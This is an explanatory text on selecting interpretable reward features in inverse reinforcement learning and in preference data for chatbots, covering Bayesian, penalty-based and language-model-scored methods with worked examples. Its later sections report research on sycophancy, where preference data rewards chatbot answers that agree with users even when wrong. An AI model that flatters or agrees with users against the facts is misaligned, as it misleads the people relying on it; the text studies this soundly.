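FIRL assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, which Ana doesn't. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), a successor by the same researchers, allows for mistakes. It uses a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that gives similar scores to similar situations. The method learns how relevant each candidate property is to similarity, and a property with no relevance doesn't affect the score. It can represent rewards that no short list of combinations would capture, but it doesn't produce a formula that a person can read.

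### Switching candidates on and off

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) kept FIRL's readable combinations but dropped its assumption of perfect behaviour. Choi and Kim used the noisily rational choice model, so an action that is odd under a reward function makes that function less probable without ruling it out. Their Bayesian method starts with a *prior*, the probability given to each reward function before looking at the data, and updates it using the recorded actions.

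The prior favours short explanations in two ways. First, each candidate has an on/off switch, and the prior makes most switches likely to be off. A candidate that is off can't appear in any combination. Second, the prior limits the number of combinations through a rule called the Indian buffet process. The rule goes through the candidates in order, tends to put each one in combinations that already contain earlier candidates, and creates new combinations less and less often. The first candidate adds α new combinations on average, the second α/2 and the tenth α/10. With α = 1 and 18 candidates, the expected total is about 3.5 combinations.

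Nobody can check every possible setting of the switches, because 18 candidates already allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144. Choi and Kim therefore use a *sampler*, a program that starts with some setting and repeatedly changes one part at random, so that it spends most of its time on probable settings. To update one candidate's switch, it holds everything else fixed and calculates the odds

on : off = L₁ × (a + n) : L₀ × (b + M − n).

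L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of the recorded actions with the switch on and off. M is the number of candidates, n is how many of the *other* candidates are on, and a and b are settings the researchers choose. The program then sets the switch at random according to these odds.

Suppose there are 40 candidates, three others are on, and a = b = 1. The prior part of the odds is 4 : 38. If including the candidate makes no difference to how well the model explains the actions, L₁ equals L₀, and the switch comes on only about 10% of the time. If including it makes the actions 20 times as probable, the odds become 80 : 38, or a 68% chance of being on. An even chance requires the actions to be 9.5 times as probable. With 200 candidates and the same three on, it requires them to be 49.5 times as probable. Each candidate therefore needs stronger evidence as the list grows, much as researchers use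 a stricter significance threshold when they test more hypotheses.

After the switches, the sampler updates which candidates belong to which combination, whether each is negated, and the weights. The share of samples in which a candidate's switch is on estimates the probability that the candidate matters, which is more informative than a yes or no. The method is slow because the probability of an action depends on the best long-run plan under the current reward, and the program must recompute that plan for almost every change it considers.

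Choi and Kim first tried the method in a simulated 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The candidate properties were statements such as "the nearest object of colour 1 is less than 3 squares away". Four colours and 32 distances gave 128 candidates. In the true reward, a square near colour 1 scored 1 if it was also near colour 2 and −2 if it wasn't. All other squares scored 0.

The method learned four features, while FIRL learned 21. Choi and Kim attribute FIRL's poorer results to its tree, which assigns each situation to exactly one combination, whereas their method allows several to apply at once. Two of the four features were the two combinations in the true reward. The other two involved colour 3, which had no effect on the reward. One of these had a small weight (0.51), but the other's was −7.29, close in magnitude to the 8.61 on the correct positive feature, so someone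 reading the list would have concluded that colour 3 mattered.

The learned reward still led to good behaviour. It did about as well as the Gaussian process method when the demonstrations were perfect and better when they contained random errors, but slightly worse on a simulated highway.

### What taxi drivers avoid

Choi and Kim also used GPS records of real taxi trips in San Francisco. They matched 500 trips by 10 taxis, covering 1,137 miles, to a map of 20,531 road segments. The 18 candidate features described the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. Every weight had to be negative, which treats each feature as something drivers avoid to some degree. In each of five rounds, the methods learned from four-fifths of the trips and predicted the rest, so that every trip was predicted once.

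| Method | Turns predicted | Share of route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights set by counting | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Best rival IRL method | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Choi and Kim's method came first on both measures, but its lead in predicting turns was only 1.3 percentage points, about twice the standard error of the difference. The next-best method used all 18 candidate features individually, so either selecting features or combining them could explain the gain. A crude rule that weighted each feature by how often drivers used roads with it came within 2.5 points of Choi and Kim's method.

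The method produced nine readable features. The largest penalty, −2.40, was on a hard left turn. The next largest, −1.98, applied when the driver was on a highway, not on a secondary street, not below 20 mph, not making a soft right turn and not going straight ahead. This means drivers avoid turning on a highway unless they are bearing right, which Choi and Kim interpret as taking an exit ramp. The "not on a secondary street" condition is redundant, because the road is already a highway.

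The weights need interpretation too. The penalty was larger for highways (−0.27) than for primary streets (−0.11), which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, 2.27 miles on average. The drivers may therefore not dislike highways as such. The penalty on hard left turns may likewise come from the wait for oncoming traffic, but waiting time wasn't among the candidates, so we can't test this with these data.

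Later researchers often let a neural network build the features, as in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Recent work has also looked for easier ways to fit such models. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) reduces IRL to standard prediction problems that neural networks can handle, but it doesn't provide a shorter list of properties.

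### Ranking candidates one at a time

The pruning method of Baimukashev and colleagues doesn't need an expert to supply the candidates, because it generates them from the numbers that describe a physical system. It has five steps:

1. Take every state variable and every product of two, including squares. With d variables, this gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates. CartPole, a standard test in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, has four variables (the positions and speeds of cart and pole), so it has 14 candidates.
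2. Estimate how common each recorded run is. The program smooths the recorded states into a density, which is high where the expert spent much of its time, and multiplies the densities of the states in each run.
3. Add up each candidate's value over each run.
4. Test each candidate separately for a link between its total and the logarithm of the run's probability, and keep the candidates with the strongest links.
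5. Fit the weights of those candidates with IRL.

The fourth step relies on the noisily rational choice model, in which a run's log-probability is the weighted sum of its features plus a constant. A feature that contributes to the reward should therefore tend to rise or fall with the log-probability.

The ranking uses the F-statistic, which for a single candidate is

F = (N − 2) × r² ÷ (1 − r²).

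N is the number of runs, and r is the correlation between the candidate and the log probability. With 200 runs, a correlation of 0.3 gives an F of about 20, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 2.

Baimukashev and colleagues compared the selected features with other choices on the task already described and two others. In Pendulum, the program has to swing a pendulum upright, and in Acrobot, it has to get a two-part arm to a certain height. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs, and higher is better. The benchmark is a program trained directly on the true reward.

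| Features used | CartPole | Pendulum | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 454.9 | −216.8 | −134.6 |
| All candidates | 114.7 | −220.8 | −132.3 |
| Hand-picked | 92.9 | −214.1 | −500 |
| State variables only | 8.4 | −467.8 | −500 |
| Benchmark | 500 | −157.0 | −73.5 |

Selecting features helped a lot on CartPole, but on Pendulum and Acrobot using all the candidates worked about as well. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or chance correlations may have hurt the full set's performance on CartPole, though they didn't test this. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the selected features still produced behaviour closer to the expert's, as measured by which states it visited. A shorter list is also easier to read, so selection is useful even where it doesn't improve the score.

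The second step is weak when applied to people, because how often something happens depends on their circumstances as well as their values. Ana waits for a bus far more often than she goes to concerts, so a method that treats common events as rewarding might wrongly assign a high reward to waiting for buses. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) partly deals with this by estimating how likely each state is given the one before it. Ana's wait then looks less like a choice, because it nearly always follows her leaving work. But the method still can't distinguish what usually happens next from what she would pick if she had alternatives.

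The same paper extends the method to four simulated walking and running robots, with products of up to three variables as candidates. For the two robots with 17 variables, this allows as many as 1,139 candidates, and the researchers had only 150 demonstrations. Selection reduced the reward to between 10 and 20 weights, depending on the robot, compared with 609 in the rival methods' neural networks. The short rewards led to higher scores on all four robots than either those networks or hand-picked features. Three of the robots still fell well short of the expert, reaching about 73% to 81% of its score. The paper doesn't report a comparison with the full list of candidates, so part of the improvement over the simpler feature sets may come from including products in the list rather than from pruning it.

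For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the paper gives the whole reward formula. Six of its twelve terms contain the robot's forward speed, which was also the main component of the true reward. The researchers also edited the formula. When they doubled the weight on the speed term, the average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the speed fell to 0.09. The speeds varied a lot within each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. Other terms, such as the product of two joint angles, are less informative because it's hard to say what it would mean for a robot to value them.

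Testing candidates one at a time can miss properties that matter. Suppose Ana gains a point for each hour of company and loses a point for each hour of travel, and her most sociable evenings tend to be the furthest away. The two effects partly cancel, so company and travel may both look unimportant when tested separately. Fitting them together would reveal both effects if her log includes some sociable evenings near home.

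### Penalising the weights

Another way to shorten a list is to fit all the weights together but charge for each one. Researchers choose the weights that minimise

(how badly the model explains the choices) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The vertical bars mean the absolute value of a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this an L1 penalty or the *lasso*. It sets many weights to exactly zero, so fitting the weights also selects the properties.

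We can see why in the simplest case, where the features don't overlap and the error grows with the square of the distance from the best-fitting weight. The penalty then moves every weight towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.3, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 becomes 0. A penalty on the squares of the weights instead divides every weight by the same number, so 0.2 might become 0.15, and it never reduces a nonzero weight to zero.

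*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard way to update the weights in IRL, which uses the difference between the expert's feature totals and those of a machine acting on the current reward. With an L1 penalty, a feature's weight stays at zero unless this difference is greater than λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and Ana averages 2.1 hours of company per evening. If a machine that puts no weight on company would plan evenings averaging 1.9 hours of it, the difference is 0.2 and company's weight stays at zero. If the machine's plans averaged 0.9 hours, the difference would be 1.2 and company would get a weight.

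The selection in this example also depends on the units. If the smaller difference were measured in minutes, it would be 12, well over 0.5, and company would be selected. Researchers therefore rescale the features first so that each varies by a similar amount across the data.

Researchers usually choose the penalty strength λ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts choices left out of the fitting. The penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, so they may refit the model without it, using only the remaining properties. This matters if anyone interprets the weights as measures of importance. When two properties nearly always occur together, a penalty may keep one and drop the other largely by chance.

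The penalty also has a Bayesian version. Choi and Kim mention the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, as a possible prior for rewards. If researchers use it as the prior for each weight, the most probable weights are those that minimise the formula above. An on/off switch shows more directly that a candidate doesn't matter, and it doesn't shrink the weights of candidates that do, but it takes much longer to compute.

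Limiting the absolute weights doesn't always select features. *Goal completion*, a post on algorithms for filling in partly specified goals, makes the absolute weights add up to 1 so that the reward stays between −1 and 1. That only fixes the scale, and the weight could still be spread over every feature on the list.

### Which method suits which data

For pairwise comparisons, an L1 penalty is probably the best place to start. Fitting is quick, and the method accounts for overlap between candidate properties, but it needs enough data to separate them.

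One-at-a-time ranking is more practical when there are many more candidates than recordings, as with the walking robots. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Researchers can also combine the two methods, using a ranking to cut a thousand candidates to fifty and then a penalty to prune the fifty. They then need to test the result on choices that neither step used.

FIRL's trees and Choi and Kim's switches are more useful when people care about combinations of yes-or-no properties. The switches handle erratic behaviour better than the trees and show how uncertain each inclusion is. The switches are a reasonable choice when there are a few dozen candidates and the situation is simple enough for a computer to solve thousands of times. They might work for Ana's evenings if researchers describe each one with a handful of facts, but not for a detailed model of her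 whole week.

### Starting from named values

All the candidates so far describe roads, objects or joints. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from named values instead. They assume somebody has already chosen the names and everyone involved roughly agrees on what they mean. Their method learns how to measure each value and then how much weight each person gives it.

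A neural network learns the measure for each value from many comparisons that concern that value alone. For comfort, for example, an expert considers two courses of action and says how much better one is than the other in terms of comfort. IRL then estimates a particular person's weights from that person's behaviour, using the learned measures as features. The method doesn't remove values from the list, but a weight near zero has much the same effect.

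They tested it in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (here, saving as many lives as possible even at great risk). Evacuating people from a severe fire scores high on proximity but may score low on professionalism. For six simulated firefighters, the method recovered the weights given to these values to within 0.002. It also correctly predicted, more than 99% of the time, which of two courses of action each firefighter would prefer.

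In the second simulation, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability (measured by fuel use), comfort (measured by a penalty that rises with speed) and efficiency (measured by travel time). The method predicted the preferences of ten simulated drivers at least 95% of the time, but some of its estimated weights were wrong. It estimated one driver's weights as 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency, when the true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Fast roads save both time and fuel, so different mixtures of sustainability and efficiency led to exactly the same routes.

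More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact frequencies with which each driver took each road, rather than a sample of trips. The estimated weights reproduced those frequencies perfectly but were still wrong.

This makes it difficult to select values by their estimated weights. If researchers dropped every value with a weight below 0.1, they would wrongly keep sustainability for the driver above. If they used 0.2, they would wrongly drop efficiency for another driver, because its true weight of 0.33 was estimated as 0.18. Any cut-off between 0.15 and 0.17 would have classified all three values correctly for all ten drivers, but we can identify that range only because we know the true weights.

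Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also give an example of how easily people can misread correct weights. A traveller gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the traveller takes the highway, although it is slower and efficiency has twice the weight. The weights depend on the units of the scores, so a larger weight doesn't show that a value takes priority.

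### Candidates that are hard to measure

None of these experiments began with a list like the one for Ana. Choi and Kim assume that an expert supplies every property that might influence the reward. Baimukashev and colleagues generate their own candidates, but only from physical quantities. The firefighters' values have human names, but formulas generated both the firefighters' behaviour and the comparisons used to teach the values. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) note in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that research on learning from corrections has also depended on hand-designed candidates.

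A property such as belonging would be harder to select even if it were on the list, because its feature would contain more error. Suppose that belonging has a correlation of 0.4 with how often Ana repeats a kind of evening, and money has a correlation of 0.25. Money is easy to measure exactly, but the feature for belonging has a correlation of only 0.5 with her actual sense of belonging. If its errors are random, researchers see a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With 200 evenings, the F-statistic for belonging is about 8, compared with about 38 if it were measured perfectly. The F-statistic for money is about 13, so money ranks higher even though belonging has the stronger link.

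A longer log would raise both statistics in proportion, so belonging might pass a fixed threshold but would still rank below money. If researchers plan to keep only the top few candidates, they would do better to improve the measure of belonging, for instance by averaging several of Ana's ratings of each evening.

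## Selecting properties from judgements about text

Language models make it easier to build a feature for belonging, because they can read an account of Ana's evening and roughly judge how much of it she spent with people who care about her. Researchers give the model the account and ask for a score from 1 to 10, so they don't have to write a formula. They can also ask the model which other properties to consider. Adding a high-level property to the list may therefore now take one sentence instead of a research project.

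The score can only reflect what the account contains. If Ana's diary mentions "dinner with Maria" without saying that Maria is her sister, the model can't take that into account. Most researchers avoid this problem by studying situations that consist entirely of text, usually chatbot answers. Chatbot developers already have large collections of people's choices between two answers, which they use to train *reward models*, neural networks that score an answer. Researchers can also use these collections to find which properties of an answer predict people's choices.

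### From two answers to a set of weights

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Propose candidate properties in words, such as "Which answer is more polite?"
2. Have a language model score both answers in every pair on each property.
3. Fit the formula for pairwise comparisons to the differences in scores, with a penalty or prior that pulls the weights towards zero.
4. Read the weights.

Here is an example with invented scores and weights. Ana tells a chatbot that she must be unsuited to climbing because the height frightened her at both of her classes. Answer A warmly agrees. Answer B explains that many beginners feel this fear and suggests starting on a lower wall.

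| Property | Score for A | Score for B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 8 | −4 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Warmth | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Agreement with the user | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to −0.2, and σ(−0.2) is about 0.45, so the model predicts that 45% of people would pick A. Without the contribution from agreement, the total would be −0.8 and the prediction would be 31%. Agreement has the smallest weight but makes a large difference here because the two answers differ so much on it.

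In practice, researchers know the choices and have to find the weights. Choosing A is evidence for a higher weight on warmth, agreement or both, and for a lower weight on accuracy. To separate the effects of warmth and agreement, researchers need pairs in which the warmer answer disagrees with the user. The penalty can then drop agreement if including agreement doesn't improve the predictions.

### Properties named in advance

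In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people's judgements encourage chatbots to flatter users. They had Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, brainstorm properties, then merged similar ones to get a list of 24. The list included being truthful, empathetic, funny and concise, as well as agreeing with beliefs the user had stated and agreeing with beliefs the user had only implied.

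GPT-4 then compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. For each property, it recorded 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were similar. A weighted sum of these numbers correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices in 1,000 pairs kept back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. With so few test pairs, chance could explain the difference.

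Sharma and colleagues used a Laplace prior, the Bayesian version of an L1 penalty, but summarised thousands of plausible sets of weights instead of taking the single most probable set. The weights therefore shrank without reaching exactly zero, and all 24 properties stayed in the model. Even the strongest property changed an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to about 56%, but small effects add up, and an answer ahead on six properties of that strength would win about 81% of the time.

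Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. This held when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed another property from the model, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. The effects of the two questions about agreement were hard to separate because a higher weight on one tended to go with a lower weight on the other, so Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect.

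Researchers can also write the list themselves, as Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) did in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They chose 13 properties, including readability, factual accuracy, bias and repetition, and added the answer's length. They used a penalty to select the most important properties, but a list of 14 leaves little to prune. One of the 13 was helpfulness. In a dataset where people had to pick the more helpful answer, a large weight on helpfulness would improve the predictions but explain almost nothing about why people chose those answers.

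Go and colleagues tested their model by using it to pick the best of 16 answers to a request. Claude 2 then compared the chosen answer with one picked at random from the same 16. The table shows how often the chosen answer won for models trained on HH-RLHF and on SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes for answers.

| Model that picked the answer | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Properties scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
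| Properties scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model built from Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same language model and data. Naming the properties helped a great deal on HH-RLHF, but the difference on SHP was well within the margin of error. The judge was also a language model, so its preferences may have partly overlapped with those of the scoring models.

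A short list of weights also makes the model less sensitive to chance variation in its training data. Go and colleagues trained two ordinary reward models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, and did the same with two models that had 14 weights. For each type, they used one model to pick the best answer from a set of candidates and compared its score for that answer with the other model's. As the number of candidates grew, the scores of the two ordinary models moved much further apart than those of the two 14-weight models.

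### Properties proposed from the data

A list written in advance can miss properties that influenced the judges. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates candidates from the judges' choices. A language model reads a pair of answers and the choice between them, then proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group.

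The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that don't help to reproduce people's choices, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, five by default. This list is called a constitution, after the lists of principles that some developers use to train chatbots. The principles have no weights, and a language model given the list determines how to apply them when it judges new pairs.

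Findeis and colleagues built constitutions from 65 pairs of answers that people had judged and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these judgements, so a constitution couldn't improve its predictions much. The researchers then reversed every judgement. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed judgements without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs for building and another 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. The constitutions must therefore contain information from the data as well as the model's own preferences.

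A reward model trained on the same small datasets did worse than Findeis and colleagues' method, though they expect that one trained on extensive data could do better. Their method tests principles one at a time to rank them, so two principles that reward the same quality can both rank highly. An optional extra round of grouping removes some of these duplicates.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidate properties from a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to represent each item in a dataset with a few active features and to approximately reconstruct the item from them. Because only a few features are active at once, each one often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the use of emojis.

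Here, 1,536 numbers represent the content of each answer, and each item is the difference between two answers' numbers. The autoencoder has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then uses the description to judge 300 other pairs. If its judgements don't match the feature's activity, the researchers discard the feature. They then estimate how well each remaining feature predicts people's choices, after allowing for the answers' lengths.

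The table compares predictions from the autoencoder's features with those of an ordinary reward model by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a pair in which the first answer won than to one in which it lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Features with reliable descriptions | Features that predicted choices | AUC, features | AUC, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
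| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Reddit (SHP) | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.833 |

The number of features that pass depends on the amount of data as well as on how many properties matter. Community Alignment is the largest dataset, and some of the features that passed there changed an answer's chance of winning by no more than 3 percentage points. Those features might not have passed in a smaller dataset.

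On Chatbot Arena, the features did almost as well as the reward model. On HH-RLHF, they achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is surprising because Sharma and colleagues' properties nearly matched a reward model on the helpfulness part of that dataset. The studies used different pairs, measures and reward models, but how they scored answers may also matter. GPT-4 was given the whole conversation and could assess whether an answer was relevant or true, while the autoencoder was given only the answers, so it couldn't detect whether they suited the request. When Movva and colleagues used the full sets of numbers and added information about how each answer related to the request, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

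Before anyone judges the answers, the autoencoder also shows which properties vary between them, and so which ones a dataset can measure. The people who wrote requests for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions to start conversations about values. The PRISM answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in topics such as community or the environment.

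Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten properties from each on five datasets. Of the 50 properties per method, 43 from theirs and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted choices. Their autoencoder found more specific properties, such as a dislike of luxury recommendations, while Inverse Constitutional AI found broader principles. Some of these broader principles still helped predict choices when the researchers put both sets in one model, so the two methods may work best together.

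### Combining named properties with a reward model

If named properties miss something that a reward model can detect, researchers can use both. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds four measurements to a reward model that takes the text as input: the answer's length, whether it refuses the request, how toxic it is, and how similar in meaning it is to the request. The model can also learn interactions between these measurements and its representation of the text.

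All ten language models tested on HH-RLHF had an AUC below 0.74 when they used the text alone. Adding the four measurements improved every model, and the best reached 0.84. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, and most of the benefit came from combining them.

The improvement may partly reflect a weak starting point. Movva and colleagues' reward model had an AUC of 0.789 on HH-RLHF from text alone, although they had removed some of the pairs. More importantly for selection, Oprea and Bâra add properties without pruning any, and most of the score comes from a network that nobody can interpret directly. Their approach helps predict choices, but its four weights don't explain what people want from an answer.

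### Comparing imagined outcomes

Another method lets researchers choose how properties vary in the data. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have two language models discuss a task, one playing a person with a stake in the result and the other a facilitator. The models agree on a small set of features, write code to measure each one, and estimate its likely range. For pandemic rules, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.

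A program then generates outcomes by picking random values within these ranges. It looks for pairs that differ in at most two features and on which the current estimates of the weights disagree most. Someone compares the two outcomes, the program updates the weights, and the cycle repeats. For Ana, the comparison might be between three hours with friends after an hour's travel and one hour with friends close to home.

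Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. It produced reward functions closer to the true ones than those a language model wrote directly. Even giving the model a very detailed description of the true reward often didn't help it write a better reward function. The method also matched or outperformed alternatives that learned from real runs of the simulations.

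However, all the comparisons came from either the true reward function or a language model. People might find it harder to compare outcomes described by a handful of numbers, particularly since many of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. The method also starts with a small set of features and doesn't prune it.

### What the scoring model means by a word

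A language model may apply a word such as "supportive" differently from a person. Suppose it gives high scores for supportiveness to answers that agree with the user. If people prefer those answers, supportiveness will get a large weight, and researchers may wrongly conclude that people were responding to support rather than agreement. A test of accuracy might not reveal the mistake, because the predictions could still be accurate, but the mistake would matter once a developer trained a chatbot to be more supportive.

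Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found some evidence of this. They selected 20 values that might lead an automated judge to reward agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A language model turned selected values into grading criteria that either emphasised or suppressed the value, and the researchers used these to train a small chatbot. Chatbots trained with the emphasising criteria inappropriately agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressing criteria. This effect is modest, given that the values were chosen because they were likely to produce it, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

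Different models can also apply the same kind of principle differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports that votes from different language models agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes from the same model. Much of the disagreement therefore isn't due to a stable difference between models. How the principles are combined also matters. Using the same principles, a model that read the whole list and a simple majority vote of the principles agreed on only 73% of pairs. A list of principles without weights doesn't fully determine which answer to choose, because it doesn't specify what to do when politeness favours one answer and accuracy the other.

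Names are particularly uncertain when a model writes them for features that were found automatically. Some researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the internal activity of a language model instead of to differences between answers. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o names the features after reading texts that activate them, and one of its names covers privacy, respect and responsible communication, which could be several properties. *SparseRM* (2025) uses such features to predict which statements are true. One of its strongest features is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks", which fits that task, but another is labelled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". From the label alone, we can't tell whether that feature detects jokes, false statements or both.

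The best response to this objection is to compare the model's scores with people's. Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand, found that it performed well, and got similar results with Claude 2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their automated grader on 299 answers to users' claims, and it matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. Two of the checks by Movva and colleagues are weaker evidence. The first shows only that one language model can apply another's description. In the second, three outside researchers judged all 47 descriptions they were shown to be clear, but a clear description can still be wrong.

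A third, more convincing check used explanations that some people who judged answers for Community Alignment had written for their choices. The autoencoder never saw these explanations. GPT-5 judged that 60% of them mentioned at least one of the four features most active for the pair of answers being compared, versus 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The method therefore often finds properties that people have in mind, although it misses many of their reasons.

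People disagree about how to apply words like "empathetic", so a model can't be expected to agree with all of them. A reasonable standard is that the model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. Researchers can test this separately for each property on a few hundred answers, paying particular attention to answers that have only one of two properties that usually occur together, such as supportive answers that disagree with the user.

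### Habits of the people who judge

Even with perfect scores, the properties that survive selection may describe how people judge answers rather than what they value. Someone comparing two long answers may pick the one that looks more organised without reading either carefully. Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare chatbots. On Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists lowered it by 48 points.

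Researchers often control for length by adding the difference in length to the model, as Movva and colleagues do. Other properties then get credit only for what length can't explain. This stops a property such as "gives detailed explanations" from getting a large weight merely because detailed answers are long. But if people like long answers because they contain useful detail, some of the credit for that detail goes to length. Researchers can control for any habit they have identified in the same way, but they still have to decide whether it is only a habit, since a person reading on a phone, for example, may have a good reason to prefer lists.

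Comparing datasets can help with that decision, because a property that people value in general should usually affect their choices in the same direction across settings. Many properties change direction. Flippant jokes, for example, raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Such a change doesn't prove that a preference is just a habit, though, because people may want different things from a forum and an assistant.

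Sometimes a weight reflects the way the answers were written. On Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, even though 75% of the judges described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, someone asked for formal outfit ideas, and the losing answer said sustainability should come first. The judges were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model that learned only the negative weight could also penalise sustainability when someone asked how to reduce their emissions. Splitting the property into relevant and irrelevant mentions would avoid this, if the data contains enough of each.

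Flattery needs a similar distinction, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. Sharma and colleagues' questions about agreement didn't cover whether the user's beliefs were correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assessed both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, using 41,783 sets of answers from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

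The gap was often largest when agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support a general preference for flattery. This is compatible with the earlier finding. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of agreement with other properties held equal, while these gaps also include the effects of warmth, length and anything else that goes with agreement.

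People may also choose a flattering answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write persuasive answers that agreed with them. Crowdworkers compared these with answers that explained the mistake, but couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers hadn't expressed these misconceptions themselves, so the wrong answers weren't flattering them, and at least some of those who chose a wrong answer were probably misled. Letting crowdworkers check the facts would help to separate being misled from preferring agreement.

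Naming a property at least lets developers correct for it. On Chatbot Arena, the strongest effect was for refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs in which the refusal feature was most active and found that people had usually chosen an answer containing unsafe content over an appropriate refusal. They reversed the judgements in 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other tests didn't get noticeably worse. But the people who made those choices may have wanted the answers they picked. The researchers reversed the choices based on their own view of what a chatbot should do, which they couldn't have learned from the choices alone.

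## Checking what the selection kept and dropped

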